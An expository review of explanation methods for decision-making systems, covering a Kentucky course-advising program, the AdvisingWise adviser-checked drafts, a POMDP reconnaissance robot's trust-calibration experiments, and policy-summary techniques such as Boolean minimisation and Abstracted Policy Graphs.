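To express the probability that an action leads to some result, the program has a scale of phrases:

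| Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|
| above 0.8 | very likely |
| above 0.5 | likely |
| below 0.5 | unlikely |
| below 0.2 | very unlikely |

Dodson and colleagues suggest that a designer could add "nearly certain" for probabilities above 0.95 and "nearly impossible" for those below 0.05, because people seldom misread words for extreme probabilities.

The Kentucky group acknowledges the weakness of such scales. Research by Silja Renooij in the Netherlands found that people attach very different numbers to the same phrase, a problem Khan also mentions. But Renooij also found that people largely agree on the order of the phrases, and that their numbers vary less when they see the phrases in an ordered list. A related study found that experienced doctors felt more confident with words than with numbers. The group concluded that a short scale with an obvious order would be safe enough.

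However, a student who reads "likely" in a single recommendation does not see the list, and cannot tell whether the word means 0.51 or 0.79. QIQ, the program that explained Harry's sneezing, had avoided this problem by printing the figure beside the phrase.

The program uses only "more likely" and "less likely" for comparisons with past students, so it describes a rise in the share of good grades from 46 to 65 per cent in the same words as a rise from 46 to 47.

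### The paragraph a student reads

The program assembles its findings into one paragraph, using a file the group calls the *concept base* to translate the model's abbreviations into readable phrases. For example, "act_PDPS" becomes the full name of the program design course. The file's only required content is a ranking of each variable's possible values, such as good above pass and pass above fail. The Mexican group's frames required much more from an expert.

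In the published example, the student first reads that the system examined possible future courses and recommends the program design course as the optimal choice given their grades and the courses open to them. They then read that this course will "best prepare" them for software engineering and discrete mathematics, and will also prepare them for algorithms. The last sentence is the comparison with past students.

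The two opening sentences are meant to build trust. Dodson and colleagues hope that students will have more confidence in a program that looks ahead. These sentences would fit any recommendation, and the reasons specific to this course come after them.

The difference between "best prepare" and "prepare" is easy to miss. In the example, software engineering and discrete mathematics have a count of 0, while algorithms has a count of 1, so one of the other courses would prepare a student better for a later algorithms course than the recommended one does. A student who cares most about algorithms would want to know which course that is, but the paragraph doesn't mention it.

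Even so, this is probably the most readable explanation from the early systems. It has no decimals, and it refers to decisions that the student will soon face. A student who does not intend to take software engineering or discrete mathematics can also see at once that the main reasons do not apply to them, and can object on that basis.

### What students and advisers thought

Dodson and colleagues planned a study to compare their "most convincing" explanations with "most coverage" ones, and positively worded advice with negatively worded advice. *Lessons Learned from Development of a Software Tool to Support Academic Advising*, by Mattei, Dodson and colleagues, describes the surveys that followed in 2011 and 2012 but reports neither comparison.

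In a paper survey, the researchers asked 65 students in introductory computer science courses, 130 in introductory psychology courses and 10 advisers to evaluate the program's advice to two fictional students. Both fictional students were halfway through a minor, one doing very well and the other struggling.

Comparisons with past students were popular. Of the computer science students who answered, 61 per cent said that when making decisions they considered how past students in their situation had done, as did 50 per cent of the psychology students. Students who had been at university longest were the most interested. When asked what they liked an adviser to explain, 65 per cent of students in their ninth semester or later chose what past students had done, compared with 47 per cent of those in their first four semesters. But the older group had only about 20 students.

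The advisers took the opposite view. Seven of the ten rated comparison with past students as the least important part of advising. Mattei and colleagues suspect that advisers feel it neglects students' individual differences, or sets a standard that will discourage some students who miss it. The second worry is somewhat justified for the struggling student in the survey.

The answers also support the group's decision to describe consequences for later courses. About half of the students liked an adviser to explain how a course would prepare them for others. Only 42 per cent of students with a grade average above 3.0, and 33 per cent of those below it, wanted to know how the adviser had arrived at the recommendation. Fewer than 8 per cent of the computer science students, and none of the psychology students, asked for more figures and statistics.

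In the survey, 73 per cent of the psychology students and 55 per cent of the computer science students said they would often or always use the recommendations as part of the university's existing software. The computer science students were more suspicious. They asked how the group had built the model and doubted that it could capture their preferences. The paragraph was not written to answer these questions, which are the kind a designer would ask.

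The ten advisers gave the advice a median of 4 out of 5 for correctness and 3 out of 5 for clarity, but seven said they would rarely or never use the system or recommend it to students. The other three would have let students use it only if the students still had to meet an adviser. One adviser saw no need "to put a computer between two humans that need to communicate". The advisers were least satisfied with the advice to the struggling student, because the program could not suggest a different subject.

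The advisers' main fear was that students would stop coming to see them. The survey gives this fear only limited support. Seven of 44 computer science students said they would use the system instead of an adviser. Mattei and colleagues report a similar share for psychology students, 27 of 165, but 165 is more than the 130 they surveyed.

The surveys did not measure whether the program's paragraph changed a student's mind, which is the most important measurement for a system meant to convince. Nor did anyone measure whether it did so more often than a list of frequencies or a bare recommendation would have. Mattei and colleagues say that they validated the method, and the students did value the kinds of reason that the program gives. But the readers were judging advice to fictional people, so they had nothing to lose by agreeing with it.

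Many students commented that they wanted to know how a course would affect their time to graduation, so the later version added an estimate, based on past cases, of how long it takes to reach a goal the student chooses. A student might read that past students have taken software engineering and gone on to pass algorithms within four semesters.

### True statements that mislead

That sentence about past students would be true even if only three of the fifty who tried had succeeded. A program that selects true statements because they are persuasive can still mislead the reader.

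The Kentucky group has a reasonable defence. The planner chooses the course before the program searches for arguments, so it only finds arguments for the course that ranks highest in the model. Printing the probabilities would not ensure a fair judgement, because people misread them. Dodson and colleagues also believe that most users want to know what to do now and have little interest in how the system works.

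This defence depends on the model being right. The researchers deliberately set that question aside because, they write, the model's correctness is irrelevant to testing a method of explanation, but it matters a great deal to a student who is about to follow the advice.

The two parts of the program differ in how well they would reveal such an error. In the two-course model with the swapped probabilities, which recommends Advanced first, taking Basics next is worth 11.6 after Advanced but only 3.96 after Basics. The program would therefore print that Advanced is the best preparation for Basics. Even a first-year student might find that strange, so the model-based part gives some protection here.

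The case-based part could have been more useful, because past grades are evidence of what really happened and might contradict a model that someone had set up wrongly. But the program uses a comparison only if it shows a better chance of a good grade than students in general have. If students with similar grades had usually done badly in the recommended course, the program would leave the comparison out, and neither the student nor a designer would see the warning.

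The model can also predict grades correctly and still give poor advice to a particular student. More than half of the students who answered questions about it were concerned with things it left out, such as the professor, the number of projects, or whether two courses would be too much in the same semester. A student who hesitates to follow the advice for one of these reasons may be right.

Recent experiments suggest that the danger is real, though they used language models and single predictions rather than MDPs. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a short table of facts whether a student had passed a course or a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also read an explanation in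 neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

The explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their judgements became no more accurate overall. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues also found signs that the more persuasive texts made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results. Explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct AI advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations helped because people accepted more good advice, and the paper warns against concluding that they had become better at recognising bad advice.

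If the Kentucky paragraphs work the same way, they would help students as long as the model is usually right about what suits them, but would do little to protect the students it is wrong about.

### Drafts that an adviser checks

A newer system for student advice handles this risk by having an adviser approve or edit every answer before the student sees it. *AdvisingWise* (Jiang, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) describes this program, which answers questions from computer science graduate students at Tufts University. It uses language models to search the university's handbook and course database, asks the student for missing details, and drafts a reply for the adviser to review.

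AdvisingWise bases its answers on documents, which it lists with page numbers or links so that the adviser can check them. It does not plan a sequence of courses or model a student's chances. When it cannot fully answer a question, it adds a note telling the adviser what is missing, a feature the Kentucky program lacked.

An expert rated 19 of the system's answers for accuracy and gave 16 of them 4 or 5 out of 5. The sample favoured questions that the handbook covers, so the share of high scores could be lower for harder questions. Of the three low-scoring replies, two did not really answer the student's question and one was misleading.

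Eight advisers also tried the system, and Jiang and colleagues report a warmer reception than the Kentucky program had. Five rated it 4 out of 5, and four said it had eased their earlier concerns about AI. The samples are tiny and the two programs do different jobs, but advisers who approve each reply also have less reason to fear that students will bypass them.

Advisers' reactions to cautious wording show why a program built to convince might avoid it. In one test question, a student who had received a C+ in a required course asked what to do next. The handbook had no explicit answer, so the draft reply used words such as "may". One adviser took this for incorrect information and gave the reply the lowest possible score for accuracy. Another did not object, because human advisers talk that way all the time.

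Most of the eight were neutral about or opposed to leaving this question to the program, and the accuracy of the draft was not their main concern. One said the reply should ask whether the student was all right before going into any rules.

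## A reconnaissance robot that explains its uncertainty

One of the Tufts advisers mistook the cautious word "may" for an error. Researchers at the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory designed a simulated robot that gave its uncertainty as a percentage, and tested whether this helped people decide when to ignore the robot. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes the robot, which scouted buildings for danger before a human teammate went in.

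The robot's decisions came from a partially observable MDP (POMDP). As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had automatically generated explanations from a POMDP before. They knew of the Mexican, Waterloo and Kentucky methods, but all three assume that the system can observe the true state, which a robot with imperfect sensors can rarely do with certainty. The Waterloo group made this assumption even for the handwashing device.

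### Beliefs and sensor readings

A POMDP has everything an MDP has, plus a set of possible *observations* and an *observation function* O, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a *belief* b, which is a probability for every possible state. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

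b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o)

The sum is over all states s. The robot calculates the probability of each state after its action, then multiplies it by the probability of the observation in that state. Dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In this invented example, the robot starts with a belief of 0.4 that a building holds gunmen. Scanning the building does not change who is inside, so the sum in the belief update equals the old belief. In the robot's model, the camera detects gunmen with probability 0.9 if they are there and raises a false alarm with probability 0.1 if they are not. The microphone picks up a suspicious conversation with probability 0.8 if there are gunmen and 0.2 if there are none. The two sensors' errors are independent.

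The camera detects nobody. The joint probability of this reading is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 with gunmen present and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 with gunmen absent, so the belief that gunmen are present falls from 0.4 to 0.04 / 0.58, or about 0.07. Then the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation. The joint probabilities become 0.04 × 0.8 = 0.032 with gunmen and 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108 without, and the belief rises to 0.032 / 0.14, or about 0.23. A friendly conversation would have lowered it to about 0.02.

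Suppose that protective gear always prevents injury but takes a minute to put on and take off, and that an injury causes a four-minute delay. At a belief of 0.23, going in without gear causes an average delay of 0.23 × 4, or about 0.9 minutes. This is slightly less than the minute the gear takes, so the robot declares the building safe.

But if the camera is broken and never detects anyone, an empty picture is no evidence. The microphone alone would put the belief at 0.32 / 0.44, or 0.73, and the teammate should wear the gear. The robot gives bad advice because its model describes a working camera. The teammate still has a clue, because the robot is only 77 per cent confident that the building is safe, and it would have been 98 per cent confident if the sensors had agreed.

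### Putting parts of the model into words

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, explain how the robot chose its advice and its words. The robot started from its current belief, simulated a limited number of steps ahead for each option and took the one with the highest expected reward, instead of computing a policy for every possible belief. It earned rewards for a completed search and a healthy teammate, and lost reward as time passed.

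The researchers wrote a sentence pattern for each part of the POMDP, but the experiments used only some of them.

| Part of the POMDP | What the sentence tells the teammate | Where the experiments used it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether the building seems safe | Every message |
| Belief | How confident the robot is, as a percentage | Confidence explanations |
| Observations | What each sensor did or did not detect | Sensor explanations |
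| Rewards | How the advice affects safety and time | Two-sensor explanations |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of injury without gear | Not used |
| Observation function | How often a sensor misses a threat | Not used |

The program filled in the numbers. To find the chance of injury, it would multiply the belief in each state by the probability of injury there and add up the results. For the rewards, it computed separate expected values for safety and time. For each value, it picked one of two ready-made sentences, depending on whether the value was positive or negative.

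Like the Kentucky group, Wang and colleagues consulted research on how people read probabilities, but they chose numbers for their confidence explanations. In one study of medical decisions, people did better with "67%" than with "2 out of 3", although they said they preferred words.

### Three missions in a foreign town

Participants played the human teammate in a web browser and had to search eight buildings in each mission. Before the participant searched a building, the robot scanned it with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then declared it safe or dangerous. The participant chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds each to put on and take off. Anyone who met danger without the gear died in the simulation, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

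Wang and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them $10 each. Each participant worked with one version of the robot for three missions. One version was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, and it was wrong about 16.7 per cent of the time, always by declaring a dangerous building safe.

Each version came with one of four kinds of message. The first gave only the verdict, the second added the readings of the camera and the weapons sensor, the third also added the microphone's, and the fourth gave the verdict with the robot's confidence in it.

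After each mission, participants rated their trust in the robot's ability and their understanding of its decisions on scales from 1 to 7. The software recorded how often they followed the robot and how often they chose correctly, which meant wearing gear if there was danger and going without if there was none.

The two 2016 papers describe largely the same experiment. The trust calibration paper analyses data from 140 people and omits the two-sensor explanations, while the other uses data from 202 and includes them. The averages for the unreliable robot were:

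| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

Three-sensor and confidence explanations did significantly better than the other two kinds of message on every measure except the last, where no difference was significant. Three-sensor and confidence explanations did not differ significantly from each other.

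### Explanations that did not help

The two-sensor explanations failed even though they were perfectly accurate. In a pilot analysis of 121 people, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, reported that among those with the unreliable robot, the explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding from 4.2 to 5.0 but did not significantly change trust or mission success.

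A participant could learn from these explanations that the camera missed gunmen and still not know what to do at the next building, because the camera would report no gunmen whether or not any were inside. Wearing the gear every time would have been safe but slow. The microphone reading and the confidence figure were useful because they tended to be different when the robot was wrong than when it was right.

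When the robot was always right, explanations made no significant difference on any measure. People who saw only its verdict followed it 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 87.8 per cent for those who also saw its confidence. The gap could be due to chance, but seeing a confidence below 100 per cent might well make someone doubt good advice.

### Following good advice and overruling bad advice

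Trust is well *calibrated* if people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The student surveys at Waterloo and Kentucky could not measure this, because nobody knew which recommendations were right for which students. In the simulation, every building either held a threat or did not, so researchers could tell when the robot was right.

Someone who always followed the unreliable robot would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People who saw only its verdict were right 71.9 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to follow it every time. People who also saw its confidence were right 91.9 per cent of the time, more often than if they had always followed it.

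The averages also allow a rough estimate of the two kinds of mistake. Let r be the share of right recommendations that people followed and w the share of wrong ones. If the robot was right five times out of six, then

share followed = 5/6 · r + 1/6 · w

share correct = 5/6 · r + 1/6 · (1 − w)

Solving the two equations for each group gives these figures.

| Message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
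|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

These are only estimates, because people who died searched some buildings again and so received a different mix of right and wrong advice. But they show why the share of recommendations followed changed so little. The helpful explanations made people follow more of the good advice and less of the bad, and these effects partly cancelled out.

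The persuasive explanations of GPT-4o's predictions had made people follow them whether they were right or wrong. The robot's messages had an advantage over those explanations because their content changed with the evidence for each building.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 2016 comparison. First, the researchers added the three-sensor and confidence explanations in a second round, after the two-sensor version had failed, and the people who saw only a verdict seem to have come from the first round, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Second, the analysis of 202 people leaves out 18 others with incomplete data, all of whom had received explanations. Some had left the simulation early. If people who were failing were more likely to leave, the reported success rates with explanations are too high.

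### Better decisions but worse diagnosis

A later experiment avoided the first problem by giving every participant robots with and without explanations. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, tested 61 people at a US military college. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings with eight versions of the robot. Every version was wrong about three buildings per mission. Half of the versions gave their confidence and half gave only a verdict.

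| | Verdict only | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Score on a test of what was faulty (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

This time explanations made people follow the robot significantly less often. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of wrong recommendations they followed fell from nearly all to about a third, while the share of right ones rose slightly, from about 86 to 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that people given explanations followed 78.9 per cent of the recommendations, close to the robot's accuracy of 80 per cent. This match is weak evidence of calibration on its own, since a person could follow 80 per cent of the recommendations, including all the wrong ones. The rise in correct decisions is much better evidence.

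Half of the versions also admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it, which had no significant effect on any measure. Half looked like a dog, and people trusted these less in the first mission, but the difference disappeared from the second mission on.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. After each mission, participants had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. When the robot gave its confidence, they felt they understood it better but scored worse on this test. Wang and colleagues suggest that people relied on the percentage when they had it, and otherwise had to work out for themselves what was wrong with the robot.

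So a confidence figure can help a user but give a designer less information. A soldier who sees "77%" may put on the gear and survive, but will not learn that the camera is broken. Three-sensor explanations might have helped both the user and the designer, but the 2018 experiment did not include them.

### High trust in an unreliable robot

In the 2016 study, explanations raised trust in the unreliable robot to about 6.1, close to the ratings for the perfect one (6.2 to 6.6). This may seem worrying, but Wang and colleagues argue that the robot was more useful when it gave explanations. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) found some support for this in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, which looked again at 105 people who had worked with the unreliable robot. Trust was highest among those who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct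 one. By the third mission, trust correlated more strongly with the share of correct decisions (0.54) than with the share of recommendations followed (0.28).

However, people may rate a robot higher just because the mission went well. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found that people who made more correct decisions also rated the robot as more benevolent, even after allowing for which version they had and how often they followed it. In the first experiment, each extra correct decision went with a rating about 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The robot's sensor readings followed a fixed script, so it had not treated these people any better.

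People's general attitudes to trust were poor predictors of whether they followed the robot. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) examined three of the group's experiments, including the 2018 one. In all three, whether people followed the robot's first recommendation predicted how often they followed it later. A standard questionnaire about trusting others did not predict this in two of the experiments, and in the third, more trusting people followed the robot less. The participants' recorded decisions are therefore the stronger part of the group's evidence.

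### One fault in a simple mission

The scripted missions made the comparisons fair but also made the fault easy to work around. In 2016 the unreliable robot had one broken sensor and made one kind of error. A participant could succeed with a simple rule, such as wearing gear whenever the microphone picked up something suspicious or the confidence fell below about 75 per cent. Real robots may have several faults at once, or a fault that leaves their confidence high. Participants also carried out the missions in a browser, where they risked only a delay.

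A better model would have removed some of the need for explanations. In 2018 the group planned to let the POMDP represent the possibility of a failed sensor, so that the robot would rely less on its camera after each missed gunman. In a later experiment they used a robot that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) during a 45-building mission. According to a summary by Gurney and colleagues, people followed this robot more often and made more correct decisions when it explained both its verdict and what it had learned than when it explained only its verdict or nothing.

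Wang and colleagues write that their sentence patterns would work for any POMDP. The calculations would work for a new task, but someone would have to write new phrases for each of its actions, observations and goals. A designer wrote the words "armed gunmen", just as an expert supplied the reasons in the Mexican group's frames.

The mission also required very little planning. Advice about one building hardly affected the next, so the robot's main difficulty was judging what was in front of it. It therefore explained what it had sensed and how sure it was, but not what it would have recommended if the microphone had picked up something else, or how it would act in a building it had not yet reached.

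## Robot controllers that answer questions about a whole policy

A soldier who worked with the reconnaissance robot could not ask it when it would classify a building as dangerous. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah at MIT built a system to answer such questions. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), they point out that people who work beside a robot need to know what to expect from it. Reading its control code may not help them, especially if the robot learned its behaviour from data.

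Hayes and Shah's system describes a robot's whole policy, whereas the Waterloo and Kentucky programs justified a single recommended action. A co-worker can ask when the robot does something, or what it does under certain conditions, and the answer covers many states, including ones the robot has not reached today.

Such an answer does not show whether the action is a good one. But the method needs no reward function, and the policy does not have to be optimal. Hayes and Shah could therefore apply it to three different kinds of controller: if-then code, a table of values learned by trial and error, and a neural network trained the same way.

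### Watching the controller run

The programmer first marks the functions in the control program that make the robot act and the variables that describe its situation. The programmer also supplies *predicates*, yes-or-no statements about the state such as "the battery is low", and an English phrase for each.

The system then records the controller as it runs and counts how often the robot takes each action in each state. If the robot was in some state 40 times and recharged 30 of those times, the estimated probability of recharging there is 0.75. The system estimates what follows each action in the same way. The result is a model of the robot's behaviour that other researchers later called a *policy graph*, with states as points and observed transitions as arrows between them. The earlier systems derived a policy from a model, whereas this one builds a model by observing an existing policy.

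### From a list of states to a sentence

Take an invented robot that delivers parcels in a hospital. Its programmer has named three predicates, which give eight possible combinations.

| Battery low | Carrying a parcel | Request waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | recharges |
| no | no | yes | fetches the parcel |
| no | yes | no | delivers |
| no | yes | yes | delivers |
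| yes | no | no | recharges |
| yes | no | yes | recharges |
| yes | yes | no | delivers |
| yes | yes | yes | delivers |

A nurse asks when the robot recharges. The three rows where it recharges are the *targets*, and the other five are *non-targets*. Reading out the target rows would be accurate, but it would require listing nine conditions.

To shorten the list, the system uses *Boolean minimisation*, a search for the shortest logical formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target. The standard procedure, the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, starts by merging rows that differ in only one predicate. The two target rows with a low battery differ only in whether a request is waiting, so that predicate drops out and leaves "battery low and not carrying a parcel". The two target rows with no request waiting differ only in the battery, so they merge into "not carrying a parcel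 and no request waiting". The algorithm then picks the fewest merged conditions that together cover all the targets, which in this case means both.

A template turns the formula into the sentence "The robot recharges when its battery is low and it is not carrying a parcel, or when it is not carrying a parcel and no request is waiting." This sentence uses four conditions instead of nine and is still correct for all eight rows.

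The nurse might also see the robot set off to fetch a parcel and ask why it did not recharge. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts the method to teams of robots and answers such questions by changing the two lists. The present state becomes the only target, and the states in which the robot recharges become the non-targets. The shortest formula that separates them is "the battery is not low and a request is waiting".

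The Waterloo program answered such questions by comparing the results of the two choices. The nurse instead learns what would have to change for the robot to act differently, but not whether recharging now would have been a mistake.

The third type of question gives a condition and asks for the action. For "What do you do when you are carrying a parcel?" the program looks up the matching rows and finds that the robot delivers in all of them. For "What do you do when a request is waiting?" it finds three different actions, and a plain list of them is not very useful.

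### Demonstrations first, users later

Hayes and Shah present their results as demonstrations on the three kinds of controller, not as an experiment with users. They say the answers help non-experts diagnose faults, which is plausible. If a programming error made the hospital robot ignore its battery, the answer about recharging would no longer mention the battery, and a nurse who had never seen the code could notice the omission.

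Boggess and her co-workers tested such answers on people, in a search-and-rescue game with several robots. They first adapted Hayes and Shah's method in the most direct way, by feeding every robot's predicates into the minimisation. One resulting answer was about a flying robot that rescues a victim. It mentioned whether a ground robot could detect a fire or an obstacle, which was irrelevant to the rescue, but left out that a ground robot has to help.

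They then wrote a second version that used knowledge of the task, such as which robots have to cooperate, to remove irrelevant robots and predicates beforehand. In a study with 116 people, participants answered an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered answers from the direct adaptation. The published sample questions include two types with two possible answers and one type with six. If the study's questions had the same mix of types, someone guessing would have got about 2.3 right on average, so the unfiltered answers may have been almost no help.

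That result damages the direct adaptation more than the original method, which Hayes and Shah designed for one robot. With a team, the number of yes-or-no variables is the number of predicates multiplied by the number of robots. This also increases computing time, because the worst-case work for Quine–McCluskey roughly triples with each added variable. The direct adaptation answered a "when" question in 72 milliseconds with three search-and-rescue robots, but with four it had not finished after an hour. The filtered version took 31 milliseconds with four robots.

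### Short answers and exact answers

The hospital example was easy because the table was complete. A system that learns from observation will usually miss some combinations. If the battery never ran low during a delivery while the system was recording, the last two rows are neither targets nor non-targets. A minimiser that can place them in either group will put them with the targets, because all four rows with a low battery then merge into a single condition, which makes the formula shorter.

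The system then answers that the robot recharges when its battery is low, or when it is not carrying a parcel and no request is waiting. This answer is one condition shorter and is correct for everything the system recorded, but a nurse would wrongly conclude from it that the robot abandons a delivery to recharge. Counting unseen rows as non-targets would avoid the error here but make the answer longer.

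In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) used Hayes and Shah's way of turning states into words to label groups of states, and found that it often produced no label. This happened for one group of states in cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. McCalmon and colleagues suspect that the method's exactness is the cause, because a predicate has to hold in every state of the group and a single exception removes it.

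Their own program, CAPS, keeps a predicate if it holds in a large enough share of the states. It labelled the same group as states where the pole is standing up, the cart is moving left or right, and the cart is on the left or in the middle. This label rules out very little, and it may be false for some of the states it covers.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a later system whose answers express uncertainty. The robots act separately, so the order in which they finish some tasks is uncertain. The program still uses Quine–McCluskey, but its answers distinguish a task that must come first from one that "may" need to. In a study, 21 people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with those from a version adapted from Hayes and Shah, for all three types of question.

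The participants in that study saw four robots and four tasks. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's answers to "when" questions contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. The adapted version did worse, giving 267 conditions that it presented as certain. Both sets of answers are too long for people to read in practice.

### Words that somebody has to supply

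All these answers depend on the predicates. Suppose the programmer of the hospital robot had left out "request waiting". The system could not then distinguish the first two rows of the table, although the robot recharges in one and fetches a parcel in the other. Boggess and her co-workers' 2022 program counts a state as a target if the robot ever takes the action there, so it would answer that the robot recharges whenever it is not carrying a parcel. Nothing in that answer would show the nurse that a predicate is missing.

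*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a test for a set of predicates. States that the predicates group together must have nearly the same Q-values under the optimal policy. A set without "request waiting" would presumably fail, because it groups two states that call for different actions. But the test requires Q-values, which a controller made of if-then code does not have.

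Software can also create the predicates, but Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Intention-aware policy graphs* that these predicates may themselves need explaining. A program might produce a predicate such as "sugar high" with an arbitrary threshold that happened to separate the data well. They see a general conflict between reliability and ease of understanding, since the most reliable account of a complex program would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to follow might be so simplified that it misleads.

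They also object that Hayes and Shah's answers cover only immediate behaviour, not the agent's goals. The nurse can find out when the robot goes to the charger but not what it is trying to achieve. In their own method, the user proposes goals the agent might have, and the program checks them against the recorded behaviour.

Language models have made the wording much more flexible. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to summarise whole policies from records of an agent's behaviour. In a study with 192 people, 75.5 per cent preferred these summaries to selected clips of the agent in action, and participants identified the policy at least as well from the summaries as from the clips. But the language model was given captions rather than raw states, and for a set of grid puzzles with keys and doors, the researchers wrote the rules that turned each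 observation into words. If those rules had left out the keys, the summaries would probably not have explained why the agent kept turning back.

### Abstracted Policy Graphs

Hayes and Shah's system also relies on the user to think of the right questions, so a nurse who never asks about low batteries will not hear about them. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) aimed to show the whole policy in a form small enough to read. Their *Abstracted Policy Graph* groups states that the agent treats alike. Each group is a node labelled with the action the agent takes there, and arrows show the probability of moving from one group to another.

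Their program builds the graph from a record of transitions, which a learning agent usually has from its training. It first discards any transition in which the agent took an action that its current policy would not take. It sorts the rest by action, starting with one group of states per action. Then it looks for groups that still mix different situations.

For this it uses the value of each state, on the reasoning that states with similar values probably lead to similar futures. For every yes-or-no feature f in a group, it computes an *importance*:

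I(f) = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. The program finds the feature with the largest importance, ignoring the sign, and splits that group in two. It repeats this until no importance exceeds a chosen threshold. Finally, it counts the recorded transitions between groups to get the probabilities on the arrows.

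Topin and Veloso tested the program on PrereqWorld, an invented manufacturing task. The agent has to make a certain item. Some items require others as ingredients, and making an item usually uses up its ingredients. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the last, which gives 0. Their smallest example has four items. Item 1 is the goal and requires items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 2 is useless. An agent that starts with nothing should make item 4, then item 3 (which uses up item 4), then item 4 again, and then item 1.

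The agent makes item 4 when it has neither item 3 nor item 4, with a value of −3, and when it has only item 3, with a value of −1. If the record contains both situations equally often, the importance of having item 3 has a magnitude of 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1. With a threshold below 1, the program splits the group, and the graph reduces the eight states in which the agent is still working to a chain of four nodes that matches the plan. Item 2 does not appear in the graph because it makes no difference to the values.

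With a threshold of exactly 1, the program would not split the group. The graph would then show that after making item 4, the agent goes to item 3 half the time and to item 1 the other half, as if by chance, although its choice depends entirely on whether it already has item 3. Topin and Veloso used a threshold of 1, but on larger tasks, and report that their graphs predicted the agent's actions consistently when the task involved no chance.

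The formula also gives little weight to rare situations. If only 1 per cent of the states in a group have some feature, but it changes the value by 10, the feature's importance is 10 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or just under 1. A threshold of 1 would leave those states hidden in the group, even though a supervisor may most want to see rare, serious situations.

### Cost, accuracy and readers

In the worst case, the work grows in proportion to the number of recorded transitions and with the square of the number of features, which is far slower than the exponential growth of Boolean minimisation. The graphs also stayed small when Topin and Veloso tried tasks with between 32 and about a billion states, and the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items.

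But for each graph of this kind, the record contained half as many transitions as there were unfinished states, or about 268 million for the largest task. The work is proportional to the size of the record, which grew with the number of states in these tests.

Smaller records may often be enough. In tasks with 15 items, and therefore 32,768 states, the program could usually identify which features affected the agent's treatment of a given state. It was right more than 93 per cent of the time when its record covered a tenth of the unfinished states, and 98.7 per cent of the time when it covered 80 per cent.

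The method assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state and that yes-or-no features describe the states. It needs a value function but, unlike the Waterloo program, not the MDP itself. Its strongest assumption is that the next group depends only on the present group, not on the agent's state within it. This is false whenever a group mixes states with different futures. In tasks involving chance, the graph's predictions became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

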